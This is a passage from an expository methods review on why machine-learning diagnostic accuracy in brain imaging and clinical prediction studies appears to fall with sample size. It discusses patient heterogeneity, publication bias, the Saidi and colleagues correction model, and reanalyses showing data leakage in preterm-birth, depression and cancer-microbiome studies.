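By the same reasoning, *d* is multiplied by √((1 + (*H* − 1)*f*)/*H*) when there are *H* equal subgroups. Schnack and Kahn drew a curve through the schizophrenia results by setting *d* to 2 and the overlap *f* to 0 and letting the number of subgroups grow in proportion to the sample. The table gives the accuracy for overlaps of 0 and 0.6.

| Subgroups | Accuracy if they share nothing (*f* = 0) | Accuracy with *f* = 0.6 |
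|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% |
| 2 | 76% | 81% |
| 3 | 72% | 80% |
| 4 | 69% | 80% |

The curve follows the decline fairly well, but only on the extreme assumption that the subgroups have no brain changes in common. Schnack and Kahn also estimated the overlap between samples from studies that had tested their classifier on a second sample, and got about 0.6 for smaller studies and 0.95 for a larger one. These figures compare whole samples, not subgroups. Still, if subgroups shared no brain changes, a model trained on a small, uniform sample should often fail completely on another sample, whereas the reported falls in accuracy are at most 10 to 15 points. The estimates also attribute the entire fall to differences between patients, so if the original accuracy was partly inflated, the real overlap was higher.

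With an overlap of 0.6, variation among patients would explain a decline in accuracy of about four points. Schnack and Kahn offer the curve as an illustration, not a rigorous fit, and they accept that chance and publication bias may also have raised the accuracies of small studies.

They find some support in dementia research. Classifiers for Alzheimer's disease seem to do well in samples of every size, while accuracy for mild cognitive impairment falls as samples grow. They suggest this is because doctors define Alzheimer's disease more precisely, so its patients are more alike. However, Mendelson and colleagues found a significant decline for Alzheimer's disease as well. Selection would also produce a steeper decline for the harder task. It did so in their resampling experiment, where the mix of patients stayed the same.

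A study by Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, which Schnack and Kahn describe, gives more direct evidence that the mix of patients matters. Half the people with schizophrenia in its first sample took older antipsychotics, which affect a brain region called the striatum, and the classifier relied partly on that region. Leaving out the striatum lowered the cross-validated accuracy by four points in that sample but made no difference in a second sample, where only 8% of patients took those drugs. The drugs therefore accounted for about four points of the original accuracy.

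In the same study, keeping only the 10% of features with the largest weights raised the cross-validated accuracy to 86.8%, but accuracy in the second sample stayed near 69%. Schnack and Kahn think the smaller model had adapted to the particular mix of patients in the first sample. But if the researchers took the weights from a model trained on that whole sample, the feature selection used data from the patients held out in cross-validation, and this leakage alone could explain the gap.

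### Scanners, diagnoses and dates

Small and large studies may also differ in what they measure. Mendelson and colleagues restricted their survey to structural scans because studies that combine several kinds of measurement tend to have fewer participants and higher accuracies. Better equipment can also raise accuracy. Schnack and Kahn cite a study that scanned the same people with both a 3-tesla scanner and a more powerful 7-tesla one, and got 67% accuracy with the first and 77% with the second. Some of that gap may be due to chance, but if small studies tend to have better measurements, their true accuracy will be higher. The problem is worse in reviews such as the one by Walle and Bargshady, where some studies used brain scans and others used heart rate or video recordings.

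Unreliable diagnoses lower measured accuracy because a classifier gets no credit for disagreeing with a wrong label. Schnack and Kahn give the formula

measured accuracy = *κ* × accuracy with perfect labels + (1 − *κ*)/2,

where *κ* (kappa) measures how well two clinicians agree beyond chance. A classifier that would score 90% with perfect labels scores 82% when *κ* is 0.8 and 70% when it is 0.5. Field trials of the current American diagnostic manual found values of 0.46 to 0.56 for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, while research interviews with a fixed structure tend to be more reliable. A shift from careful research diagnoses to routine clinical ones could therefore produce a large decline. It would not explain the low accuracies in the depression competition, though, because trained raters diagnosed those participants with a structured interview.

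Publication date also makes the effect of sample size harder to isolate. Vieira and colleagues found that most schizophrenia and psychosis studies up to 2015 reported accuracies between 70% and 100%, while later ones ranged from chance to 85%. The later studies tended to have larger samples, but they were also more likely to include several sites, compare several algorithms or test the model on independent data. If analysts became more careful over time, reported accuracy would fall as samples grew even if sample size itself had no effect. Comparing small and large studies from the same years would help separate the effect of sample size from that of more careful analysis.

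### What subsampling can settle

Drawing small samples from a single dataset removes all these differences between studies. Flint and colleagues did this and used the results to argue against Schnack and Kahn's explanation that small studies have more similar patients. Even a dummy classifier that ignored the scans gave widely varying accuracies in small samples, so similarity among patients can't be the reason for the spread. Chance explains it, but accuracy in the small samples was not inflated on average. Chance would therefore make reported accuracy decline with sample size only if low results went unreported.

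When Mendelson and colleagues added selection to their resampling experiment, reported accuracy fell as sample size grew, so chance and selection are enough to produce a decline when the population stays the same. The experiments don't show how much of the decline in real literatures is due to chance and selection. Forty people drawn at random from a mixed dataset are themselves a mixed group, whereas a real study of 40 people may have recruited them all at one clinic. Random subsampling therefore removes the difference in diversity between small and large studies that Schnack and Kahn consider important, so it can't test whether that difference matters.

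### Tests between the explanations

Testing a small study's model on new patients could separate the explanations if researchers recruited them in exactly the same way. Accuracy should fall on these patients if the original figure was optimistic, but if the original patients were merely alike, it should fall only among other kinds of patients. Most validation studies change the population, so a fall fits both explanations. One of the schizophrenia studies that Schnack and Kahn discuss drew both of its samples from the same cohort, and accuracy rose from 77% to 84%. The rise gives no hint that the first figure was optimistic, but the second sample had only 32 people and a standard error of about seven points.

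Researchers can also remove selection by publishing every result. Vieira and colleagues used nested cross-validation to test four algorithms on three sets of brain measurements at each of five sites, and published all 60 accuracies. The table gives the average and the highest of the 12 results from each site.

| Site | People | Average accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 142 | 52% | 62% |
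| Utrecht | 162 | 58% | 62% |
| Santander B | 210 | 59% | 63% |
| Santander A | 220 | 59% | 70% |
| Chengdu | 222 | 62% | 71% |

Accuracy rises with sample size here, as it normally does when a model has more training data. We would expect this if selective reporting caused the usual decline in accuracy with sample size. The evidence is weak, though, because there are only five sites, they are fairly similar in size, and each accuracy has a standard error of about four points. Vieira and colleagues suggest that the sample sizes varied too little to reveal a decline.

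Their next test gives some support to the other side. They applied the best models from Chengdu and Santander A, which had scored about 70%, to the other four sites, where accuracy averaged 54% and 52% respectively. Picking the best of 12 models on about 220 people should inflate the score by roughly five points at most, so most of the fall probably reflects differences between the sites. Vieira and colleagues mention scanner settings, ethnicity and how clinicians interpret diagnostic criteria as possible reasons.

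A model trained on data from several sites could learn what their patients have in common, so poor transfer between sites does not prove that pooling their data would lower accuracy. Varoquaux notes that very few studies have run the same pipeline on both a large, varied group and a smaller, well-controlled one. In the exception he cites, Abraham and colleagues found that pooling data from many sites improved the recognition of autism, a highly varied condition. In that case, the benefit of the extra training data outweighed any harm from the added variety.

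To measure the harm separately, researchers would have to compare uniform and varied samples of the same size. *Population heterogeneity in clinical cohorts affects the predictive accuracy of brain imaging* offers a way to build such samples. It combines many differences between participants into a single score and relates diversity on that score to prediction accuracy, including for autism. A team could measure the effects of selection and of varied patients in the same data if it also picked the best of many pipelines in each sample and tested that pipeline on similar new people, as Mendelson and colleagues did.

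## Estimating true accuracy from a biased literature

Nobody can rerun all the studies in a field, but it may be possible to estimate their true accuracies from the published ones. Saidi and colleagues published a method for this in *Patterns* in 2025 that needs only each study's sample size and reported accuracy. It attributes the whole decline in reported accuracy as sample size grows to optimism, so it makes no allowance for small studies having more uniform patients.

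### Building the model

Estimation starts from the power-law learning curve *A* + *αn^β*, which represents the average true accuracy that a field's pipelines reach with *n* patients. *A* is the curve's upper limit.

Overfitting to the test set adds *ζ*/√*n* to the average reported accuracy. This form comes from √(*t*/*n*), the worst-case error after *t* adaptive uses of the same data. Making *ζ* constant means assuming that every study reuses its test data equally often and treating a worst-case limit as an average.

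Chance error follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *c*/√*n*. For a true accuracy of 70%, the standard-error formula gives a *c* of 0.46 if the team tests on all *n* patients. The accuracy that a team measures is therefore

*A* + *αn^β* + *ζ*/√*n* + chance error.

The team publishes only if this reaches a threshold *γ_n*, which falls as *n* grows. The average published accuracy follows from the truncated-normal formula used earlier for a fixed threshold:

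*A* + *αn^β* + *ζ*/√*n* + (*c*/√*n*) × *λ*, where *λ* = φ(*z*)/(1 − Φ(*z*)).

Here *z* is the distance from the average measured accuracy up to the threshold, in standard deviations.

The table uses the values from Saidi and colleagues' first simulation: *A* = 0.78, *α* = −1.24, *β* = −0.76, *ζ* = 0.45 and *c* = 0.50. The threshold, chosen here for illustration, is 75% plus 50/√*n* percentage points.

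| Patients | True accuracy | With overfitting | Threshold | Share published | Average published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65.3% | 75.3% | 86.2% | 17% | 92.1% |
| 50 | 71.7% | 78.0% | 82.1% | 28% | 86.5% |
| 100 | 74.3% | 78.8% | 80.0% | 40% | 83.6% |
| 200 | 75.8% | 79.0% | 78.5% | 55% | 81.5% |
| 500 | 76.9% | 78.9% | 77.2% | 77% | 79.8% |
| 1,000 | 77.3% | 78.8% | 76.6% | 92% | 79.0% |

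True accuracy rises by 12 points while published accuracy falls by 13. The threshold causes the fall in this example, since accuracy with overfitting alone rises and then stays almost level. In the second simulation, where *α* is −0.75, *β* is −0.57 and *ζ* is 0.85, overfitting alone is enough to cause a fall. With a limit of 75%, the average accuracy before any selection falls from 80.4% at 20 patients to 76.2% at 1,000.

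The normal distribution fits very small studies poorly because it has no upper limit. In the first row of the table, it would put about 8% of the published results above 100%. This matters for real data because four of the 31 Alzheimer's studies that Saidi and colleagues analyse reported an accuracy of exactly 100%.

### Fitting the model to published results

The fitting has to find *A*, *α*, *β*, *ζ* and *c* without knowing the threshold. It works as follows:

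1. Draw a line below which the lowest tenth of the reported accuracies lie, and discard those studies as outliers.
2. Put the remaining sample sizes in order and move along them two at a time. The lowest accuracy in each pair of neighbouring sizes serves as the threshold there.
3. For a trial set of values, calculate the mean and variance that published accuracies should have at each sample size.
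4. Search for the values that bring both close to the observed means and variances. The search uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the better candidates. Among the best compromises, the match to the means decides.
5. Draw studies at random with replacement, refit the model, and repeat this 10,000 times to get a 95% interval.

The variance is useful because a threshold squeezes the published results together. The variance of the results that pass is

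(*c*²/*n*) × (1 + *zλ* − *λ*²).

In the row for 100 patients, the standard deviation is 5 points among all studies but 2.8 among the published ones. If published results from studies of the same size vary less than chance error alone would make them, many lower results probably went unpublished.

The search also has fixed bounds, including upper limits of 1 for *ζ* and 0.5 for *c*. With 100 patients, this means overfitting can add at most 10 points on average, and the standard deviation can be at most 5 points. Real results often vary more than this, especially when they come from a small held-out test set.

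### Two tests with known answers

In the first experiment, Saidi and colleagues used the model itself to simulate results from 100 teams at each of several sample sizes from 20 to 1,000. They hid every result below a threshold and fitted the model to the rest. They did this with seven sets of values, and the estimated learning curves were close to the true ones each time. The method therefore works when its assumptions are exactly right and there are many results for each sample size.

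The second experiment simulated actual classifiers. Each case had ten features, and the diagnosis depended on two of them in one problem and five in the other. Twenty teams selected features using all their data, including the test cases, then trained on 70% of the cases and tested on the other 30%. The fitting used only the accuracies above a threshold. Saidi and colleagues obtained the true curve by training without this leak or the threshold and averaging 100 repetitions. The estimates were again close to the true curve.

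This is a better test because the errors came from a real mistake rather than from the formula. But with only ten features to choose from, the leak can't inflate accuracy much. Studies that choose from thousands of brain measurements can inflate it far more. Both experiments also used the same kind of sharp threshold that the model assumes.

### Estimates for brain disorders

Saidi and colleagues then applied the method to results collected by earlier surveys, including the brain-imaging review by Arbabshirani and colleagues. The table gives the estimated limit *A* for each field. For three fields, they compared the estimate with a large study published after the survey.

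| Field | Estimated limit | 95% interval | Later large study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, brain scans | 88% | 84–96% | 91% |
| Alzheimer's disease, speech | 79% | 75–83% | – |
| Other cognitive impairment, speech | 76% | 71–86% | – |
| Schizophrenia, brain scans | 73% | 70–81% | 80% |
| Autism, brain scans | 87% | 80–93% | 75% |
| Autism, several kinds of data | 72% | 65–77% | – |
| ADHD, brain scans | 59% | 50–68% | – |

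The results for Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia fall inside the intervals, and the autism result falls well below. Saidi and colleagues regard the first two as agreement, but these comparisons are not clear-cut.

Their table lists the Alzheimer's study with a sample size of 85,721, but that is the number of scans on which its network first learned to recognise a person's sex. The network then learned to detect Alzheimer's disease from 6,857 scans of about 1,080 people. Those people came from ADNI, the public collection that most earlier studies used, so the study is not a fully independent check.

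The schizophrenia figure comes from Yan, Calhoun and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminating schizophrenia using recurrent neural network applied on time courses*. They scanned 558 patients and 542 controls at seven Chinese sites. Their classifier reached 80.2% when they tested it on each site in turn after training it on the others. It reached 83.2%, which is above the estimated interval, when they pooled the sites and used ordinary cross-validation. Picking the best of the 12 models they compared can't explain much of this, because with 1,100 people and scores correlated at 0.75, it would add only about one point.

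Choosing a different study would have led to a different conclusion. *Detecting schizophrenia at the level of the individual* used five sites with different scanners and recruitment criteria. When the researchers held out one site at a time, accuracy was 50% with whole-brain images and between 63% and 68% with measures of connectivity, all below the interval of 70% to 81%. Yan and colleagues' sites had used the same recruitment criteria and coordinated their scanning, which probably made classification easier.

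The table has no comparison study for ADHD, but *Separated Channel Attention Convolutional Neural Network (SC-CNN-Attention) to Identify ADHD* reports 68.6% on data from several sites, also holding out one site at a time. This is just above the upper end of the interval.

The curve represents the average of a field's pipelines, so an unusually good pipeline could exceed *A* without contradicting the model, although Saidi and colleagues describe *A* as the limit of prediction in the field. The high results for schizophrenia and ADHD are therefore less of a problem for the method than the low result for autism, where a model presented as the best so far scored 12 points below the supposed average limit.

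### One curve for a whole field

The model treats every study in a field as a noisy measurement of the same learning curve. But studies differ in their patients, scanners, features and algorithms, and these differences do not shrink as samples grow. According to *Generalizable neuromarker for autism spectrum disorder across imaging sites and developmental stages*, reported performance in autism imaging ranges from 60% to 90% depending on sample size, the type of cross-validation and the choice of brain features.

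A single curve fits the ADHD data badly. With a limit of 59% and the most generous values the bounds allow, studies of 1,177 people should average at most 62% before selection, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. One of the 20 studies had that many people and reported 90%, which would be 19 standard deviations above that average.

Even this result can be fitted by setting a very high threshold. The procedure compares published accuracies with the formula's average for them, which is always above the threshold, however few studies would pass. It therefore doesn't penalize a solution in which only one study in a billion gets published. A method that also estimated the share of missing studies could rule out such solutions.

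### Telling learning from overfitting

The learning term *αn^β* lowers the reported accuracy of small studies, and the overfitting term *ζ*/√*n* raises it. If *β* is exactly −0.5, the two terms combine into (*α* + *ζ*)/√*n*, and the data determine only the sum *α* + *ζ*. For example, *α* = −0.75 and *ζ* = 0.85 would give the same reported accuracies as *α* = −0.5 and *ζ* = 0.6.

Saidi and colleagues acknowledge this. Their proof requires *β* to stay away from −0.5, but the search does not enforce it. The problem also arises some way from that value, as in their second simulation, where *β* is −0.57. Replacing *α* = −0.75 and *ζ* = 0.85 with −0.5 and 0.66 changes the average accuracy before selection by less than 0.3 percentage points at every sample size from 20 to 1,000. This difference is too small to detect with any realistic number of studies. Yet the true accuracy at 20 patients is 61.4%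 with the original values and 65.9% with the replacements.

The limit *A* is less affected, since both terms vanish in very large samples. But the corrected accuracy of small studies becomes unreliable, and a reader would need it to judge how inflated a particular small study is. All seven simulated settings had *β* between −0.57 and −0.95, so the tests did not include the value at which the two terms merge, or any slower learning curve.

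### Thresholds from one or two studies

Using the lowest published accuracy as the threshold works well when there are many results for each sample size. With 100 simulated teams, the lowest accuracy that passes will usually be close to the real threshold. Real fields have far fewer results per sample size. The 31 Alzheimer's studies have 25 different sample sizes, 20 of which occur only once, and the 17 autism studies have 16 different sizes. Most sample sizes therefore have no variance to match, and the threshold is the lower of about two results.

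This can create a correction where none is needed. Suppose every study is published and the accuracies are unbiased. The lower of two results will be, on average, 0.56 standard errors below the true accuracy. An analyst who treats the lower result as the publication threshold, and who knows the size of the chance error, will conclude that many lower results are missing. The estimate of true accuracy will be about 1.4 standard errors too low, or roughly six points with 100 patients. The full method also estimates the size of the chance error, so the mistake could be smaller.

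Saidi and colleagues prove that the true curve can be recovered even if the threshold is unknown, but their proof requires many published results at every sample size. Estimating the average to within a tenth of a standard deviation would take on the order of 100 studies of each size, and more if the threshold keeps most of them from being published. Saidi and colleagues acknowledge that the theory gives little guidance on how many studies are enough in practice.

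Discarding the lowest tenth of studies is also hard to reconcile with a publication threshold, because a strict threshold would have kept those results from being published. Saidi and colleagues remove them to make the data fit the assumption. They suggest that future work use a soft threshold, under which weak results are less likely to be published but still can be.

The bootstrap intervals do not capture most of this uncertainty. Each bootstrap sample is redrawn from the published studies in the survey, so its lowest accuracy cannot be lower than the lowest in the original sample. Assuming the model is right, the intervals show how much the estimate depends on which studies the survey happened to include.

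### Leakage that leaves no trace

The method identifies optimism by how it shrinks as sample size grows. In an online discussion of the preprint, a commentator pointed out that some leakage, such as using information from the future, causes inflation that does not shrink. The formula cannot distinguish a ten-point inflation at every sample size from a limit *A* that is ten points higher.

Saidi and colleagues replied that this type of leakage was unlikely in their data, because the classifiers recognise a current condition rather than predict a future one. They added that the observed decline was evidence of a bias related to sample size. Their first argument is reasonable for information from the future, but classifiers of a current condition can still recognise a scanner or match slices from the same patient. The decline shows only that some of the bias shrinks as samples grow. A field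 can also have bias that does not shrink, which the method would leave in place. The journal article now lists this as a limitation, giving the example of predictors that act as proxies for the diagnosis.

Reuse of public data can also break the assumption that overfitting decreases as studies get larger. Hundreds of teams may use a large public dataset, while a single group uses a small private one. If the number of uses (*t*) grows in proportion to the number of patients (*n*), √(*t*/*n*) stays constant and overfitting does not decrease.

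### Two readings of the autism result

*Deep Learning Approach for Classification and Interpretation of Autism Spectrum Disorder*, the autism study in the comparison, reached 74.8% accuracy in ten-fold cross-validation on ABIDE, a public collection of brain scans from many sites. Saidi and colleagues give its sample size as 1,026, so the standard error is about 1.4 points, and chance can't explain the gap between its accuracy and the estimated limit of 87%. They suggest researchers may still be able to improve their models on large samples.

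This has some support. ABIDE pools scans from many sites, which makes the task harder than it would be at a single clinic, and better methods might overcome part of that difficulty. *Explainable AI for Autism Diagnosis* (2024) reports 98.2% accuracy on a version of ABIDE. But that is 23 points above the earlier study's result on much the same data and well above the estimated limit, so without replication it is weak evidence that such accuracies are attainable.

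Most other results on ABIDE are much lower. The study that reached 74.8% presented it as a new record, citing earlier accuracies of 70.2%, 70.3% and 74.5%. *Reproducible neuroimaging features for diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder with machine learning* reports an AUC of 0.86 on ABIDE and 0.80 on another large dataset. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, these AUCs correspond to accuracies of about 78% and 72%.

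The correction may instead have been too small. The 17 autism studies have a simple average accuracy of 87%, the same as the estimated limit, so the correction made effectively no difference at large samples. This is because accuracy in these data hardly declines as sample size grows. Two of the four largest studies, with 252 and 640 people, reported 91% and 90%. The method can correct little if a few large studies are also inflated or examined unusually distinct groups of patients.

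The estimate from the other autism survey supports the same conclusion. Its limit is 72%, with an interval of 65% to 77% that contains the ABIDE result and does not overlap with the interval from the brain-imaging survey. This survey also covers behavioural and other measurements, so the two limits need not be equal, but it would be odd if adding those data lowered the limit by 15 points.

The gap seems more likely to come from an insufficient correction, though the mix of patients in ABIDE may account for part of it. The comparison is also an imperfect test of the method, because a large study that scores below the interval may have a model that needs improvement, and the accuracy of one that scores above it may be inflated. Only large studies with demonstrably sound methods and the same kind of patients as the small ones could show that an estimate was wrong.

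### Other ways to correct a literature

Trim-and-fill, a simpler correction used in ordinary meta-analyses, assumes that a funnel plot should be symmetrical. It removes the most extreme small studies until the plot is balanced, recalculates the average, then restores those studies and adds invented mirror images of them on the other side. *Machine learning methods for the detection and prediction of cognitive impairment*, a review of models for Parkinson's disease, applied it after Egger's test had found asymmetry. Trim-and-fill attributes all asymmetry to missing studies, even if overfitting in small studies caused it, and does not allow for true accuracy rising with sample size.

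Some reviews check for bias but don't correct the average for it. *Clinical prediction rules for cognitive outcomes post-stroke* found no significant asymmetry and no significant effect of sample size among 17 studies. The pooled AUC was 0.88 for machine learning and 0.79 for conventional regression. Machine learning may predict better, or its results may be more inflated, and there are too few studies for the tests to distinguish between these explanations.

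A third option is to fit a straight line to the accuracies plotted against 1/√*n* and read off the value where 1/√*n* reaches zero, which corresponds to an infinitely large study. Egger's test uses a similar line. In the simulated example above, fitting the line to the average published accuracies gives a limit of 77%, close to the true 78%. This method can't estimate the true accuracy of small studies, but it doesn't need a threshold or a genetic algorithm.

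The next table applies this line to the study lists that Saidi and colleagues published with their preprint. Every study has equal weight, including those they discarded as outliers.

| Condition | Studies | Plain average | Straight line (95% interval) | Saidi and colleagues (95% interval) | Large study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 31 | 90% | 80% (73–86%) | 88% (84–96%) | 91% |
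| Autism | 17 | 87% | 79% (67–91%) | 87% (80–93%) | 75% |
| ADHD | 20 | 76% | 66% (57–76%) | 59% (50–68%) | 69% |

The line's estimates are closer to the large study's results for autism and ADHD, while Saidi and colleagues' method is much closer for Alzheimer's disease. Three comparisons are too few to establish which is better, but they show that the choice of correction can change the estimate by seven or eight points, about as much as the optimism it is supposed to remove. The wide interval for autism is probably appropriate, since 17 scattered results provide little information about the true accuracy.

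All these methods assume something about which results are missing. *Publication bias is bad for science if not necessarily scientists* argues that a very well-informed reader can in principle still learn from selectively published data. Such a reader would have to know how the selection works. The model of Saidi and colleagues instead assumes a sharp threshold and a fixed rate of shrinkage.

Reviewers can instead assess each study's methods, exclude the flawed studies and average the results of the rest. This can remove bias from leakage that is the same at every sample size, which corrections based on sample size can't detect. But it works only if the papers describe their methods well enough to reveal the flaws, and it can't account for unpublished studies.

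## How far accuracy falls after correction and on new patients

Correcting the accuracy reported across a whole literature from the pattern of its results requires many assumptions. Researchers can measure inflation more directly by repeating a published analysis without its error, or by testing a finished model on new patients. If a reanalysis uses the same data and changes only the faulty step, the fall in accuracy shows how much that step inflated the original result. When a model is tested at another hospital, a fall in accuracy reflects both inflation and real differences between the two groups of patients.

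### Splitting a fall into its parts

Apart from chance error in the new test set, the fall has two parts:

reported accuracy − accuracy on new patients = (reported accuracy − true accuracy in the original population) + (true accuracy in the original population − true accuracy in the new one).

On average, the first bracket is the optimism, and the second is the real difference between the populations.

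Suppose a study with equal numbers of advanced and early tumours finds that a model detects 90% of the advanced ones and 60% of the early ones, for an overall sensitivity of 75%. At a second hospital, where only a fifth of the tumours are advanced, the model's sensitivity is 58%. The original detection rates would give 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66% with this mix, so the change in mix explains 9 of the 17 lost points.

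The other 8 points could come from optimism or from a different scanner. To find out, the team can test the model on new patients at the first hospital. If it finds 70% of tumours there, with the same mix as before, optimism accounts for 5 points and other differences between the hospitals account for the remaining 3.

Real patients differ in more than one way, so analysts usually weight individual patients instead of dividing them into two tumour groups. They fit a model that uses age, severity and other characteristics to estimate whether a patient came from the original sample or the new one. They then give more weight to the original patients who resemble the new ones and recalculate the accuracy. This adjusts only for characteristics that both hospitals recorded, and it fails if the original study had no patients like the new ones.

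Noisier measurements also lower accuracy. *Evaluating biomarkers and prediction models with E2P Simulator* (Karvelis, Felsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a web tool that calculates such effects. If *d* is the gap between the average scores of patients and controls in standard deviations, the AUC is Φ(*d*/√2). When a measurement is equally reliable in both groups and the diagnoses are correct, noise multiplies *d* by the square root of the reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. A predictor with a noise-free *d* of 1.5 would have an AUC of 0.84 with a reliability of 0.9, and 0.79 with a reliability of 0.6. The AUC could therefore fall by 0.05 in a clinic that takes measurements more hastily, even if the original study's estimate was not inflated.

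Differences between populations can also hide optimism. If the new patients are easier to diagnose, an inflated accuracy may appear to hold up.

### Preterm birth: the same studies with one step moved

The clearest reanalysis concerns predicting preterm birth (before 37 weeks). A public dataset contains recordings of the womb's electrical activity, made with electrodes on the abdomen, one from each of 300 pregnancies. Only 38 of these pregnancies ended in preterm birth. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) found 24 machine-learning studies of these recordings, many reporting nearly perfect results.

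They suspected that 11 of the studies had balanced the classes by oversampling before splitting the data, which puts near-copies of test cases into the training set. They rebuilt all 11 and ran each with oversampling before the split and again with oversampling after it. Where a paper left out a detail, they made the most favourable choice. The table shows averages for the seven studies that had reported an AUC.

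| Version of the analysis | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| As published | 0.95 |
| Rebuilt, oversampling before the split | 0.96 |
| Rebuilt, oversampling after the split | 0.55 |
| Rebuilt, best of 19 oversampling methods, after the split | 0.57 |
| Rebuilt, no oversampling | 0.49 |

Moving one step of the analysis removed nearly all of the apparent predictive ability. With 38 preterm and 262 term births, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05, so a corrected AUC of 0.55 is hard to distinguish from chance. Vandewiele and colleagues could get close to the published results only by putting that step in the wrong place, which is strong evidence that the original teams had made the same mistake.

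They also generated 10,000 cases with five random numbers each and labelled a random tenth of them positive. Oversampling before the split gave an AUC of 0.95 on these meaningless data, compared with 0.48 after the split. The large sample did not prevent this inflation, because each synthetic case still lay close to the original cases it came from.

*Prediction of Preterm Deliveries from EHG Signals Using Machine Learning*, one of the 11 papers, reported that no classifier had an AUC above 0.61 before oversampling and that most recognised no preterm births. The researchers attributed this to the shortage of preterm cases and oversampled them. Vandewiele and colleagues list the paper's final AUC as 0.92 and their own corrected AUC as 0.61.

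Three of the 24 preterm birth studies appeared to have sound methods, and their results were modest. One reached 89% accuracy on a subset of recordings where always predicting a term birth would score 86%. Another raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.60 by adding a new feature. The third had a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 71%. In a sample with equal numbers of term and preterm births, 70% of the women its model flagged would deliver early. At the dataset's preterm birth rate of about 13%, only 26% would. Karvelis and colleagues recommend this kind of recalculation because researchers often test models on artificially balanced groups. Eight of the preterm birth studies had cross-validated on a selected part of the dataset, which avoided the imbalance.

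Rebuilding 11 studies takes a lot of work, but readers can find some errors from the published numbers alone. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) proposes checking whether a paper's scores could have come from the experiment it describes. For example, a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 90% on the 300 recordings would imply an accuracy of 91%. If a paper reported 93% with the same sensitivity and specificity, its test data must have contained about equal numbers of term and preterm cases, unlike the original dataset.

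High figures still appear in this field. *Combination of Feature Selection and Resampling Methods to Predict Preterm Birth*, published in 2022, criticises the oversampling error and reports an AUC of 0.945. Its best strategy used a genetic algorithm to select features and did not resample the training data afterwards. The study avoided the oversampling error, but a long search on 38 preterm births could easily have found features that fit by chance. Testing those features on recordings from new pregnancies would show whether they are predictive.

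### Depression treatment: leaving out the flawed studies

Reviewers rarely redo every study's analysis, but they can exclude the flawed studies and average the rest. Long and colleagues (2024) pooled studies that predict whether a treatment for depression will work, and found that brain scans predicted better than clinical information. In *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025) found that many of these studies had selected their predictors using the whole dataset, including the test patients.

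| | Brain scans | Clinical information |
|---|---|---|
| Studies with apparent leakage | 20 (45%) | 5 (38%) |
| Log odds ratio, all studies | 2.53 | 1.62 |
| Log odds ratio, without those studies | 2.02 | 1.32 |
| Equivalent accuracy, before and after | 78% and 73% | 69% and 66% |

The log odds ratio is the natural logarithm of the diagnostic odds ratio. If sensitivity and specificity both equal *s*, it is 2 ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), and solving this for *s* gives the accuracies in the last row. Brain scans still predicted better after the exclusions, but the evidence was weaker (*p* = 0.04) and the results of the remaining studies varied more than Long and colleagues had reported.

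The flawed brain-scan studies probably overstated accuracy by more than the five-point fall, because the original average also included the sound studies. If every study had equal weight, the excluded brain-scan studies would have averaged a log odds ratio of about 3.15, equivalent to 83% accuracy, which is ten points above the studies that remained. But the two groups may also differ in their patients, treatments and sample sizes, so comparing them measures the inflation less cleanly than moving one step in the same analysis would.

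The accuracies in the remaining studies may be inflated too. Many of these studies used leave-one-out cross-validation, which van de Mortel and van Wingen say can overestimate performance in small datasets. Leave-one-out does not raise scores on average, so it would inflate the reported accuracies only if the lucky results were also selected.

*Genomic Machine Learning Meta-regression* (Barnett, Onete and colleagues, 2022) collected 77 models from 41 studies that used genetic variants to predict disorders. It kept flawed studies and used regression to compare them with sound ones. The average AUC was 0.77. AUC was higher when researchers had chosen the variants using the test data, and when they reported tuning more settings.

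Their results for sample size may help explain why larger studies report lower accuracies. Among models tuned without the test data, those with larger training sets had higher AUCs, as a learning curve would predict, but training size made no significant difference among models tuned with the test data. AUC also rose with training size for models with no tuned settings, but this relation became negative as the number of tuned settings grew. The greater variety of patients in larger samples would not, by itself, obviously explain why the effect of sample size depends on tuning.

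This supports the view that selection and leakage can reverse the learning curve. But the comparison is between different studies, and they cover 27 disorders, some of which are easier to predict than others. The AUC averaged 0.81 for autoimmune disorders and 0.74 for psychiatric ones.

### The disputed cancer microbiome

Sometimes a reanalysis shows that an analysis was wrong but doesn't produce a corrected accuracy that researchers agree on. In 2020, Poore and colleagues reported in *Nature* that most types of cancer have a distinctive mix of microbes. They used DNA and RNA sequences from 17,625 samples in the Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, and most of their models had accuracies between 95% and 100%. Some of these models used blood samples, which raised hopes of a blood test for cancer.

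Gihawi, Ge and colleagues became suspicious because some models relied on microbes known only from oceans, plants or extreme environments. They found two errors, which they reported in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023).

The first error was in the microbe counts. Almost all the sequences in a tumour sample are human. Poore and colleagues had removed those that matched a human reference genome, but the matching is imperfect, so millions of human sequences remained in a typical sample. The software then compared these with a database of microbial genomes, many of which contain human DNA mislabelled as bacterial, and so counted human sequences as microbes. In 156 bladder cancer samples, Poore and colleagues had counted an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* sequences per sample, while Gihawi and colleagues counted an average of 36.

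The second error came from normalisation, a step meant to remove differences between laboratories. One virus had a count of zero in every sample except one, where the count was two. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 samples of an adrenal cancer had the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 of all the other samples had a value that low. A classifier could therefore use this value to recognise 90% of these cancers, even though the virus was absent.

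The two errors would affect accuracy on new patients differently. If human sequences miscounted as bacteria differ between cancers, a classifier could use them to diagnose new patients correctly, although the microbial explanation would be wrong. A pattern that normalisation creates among the samples in one dataset is leakage, because a new patient's sample would not have it.

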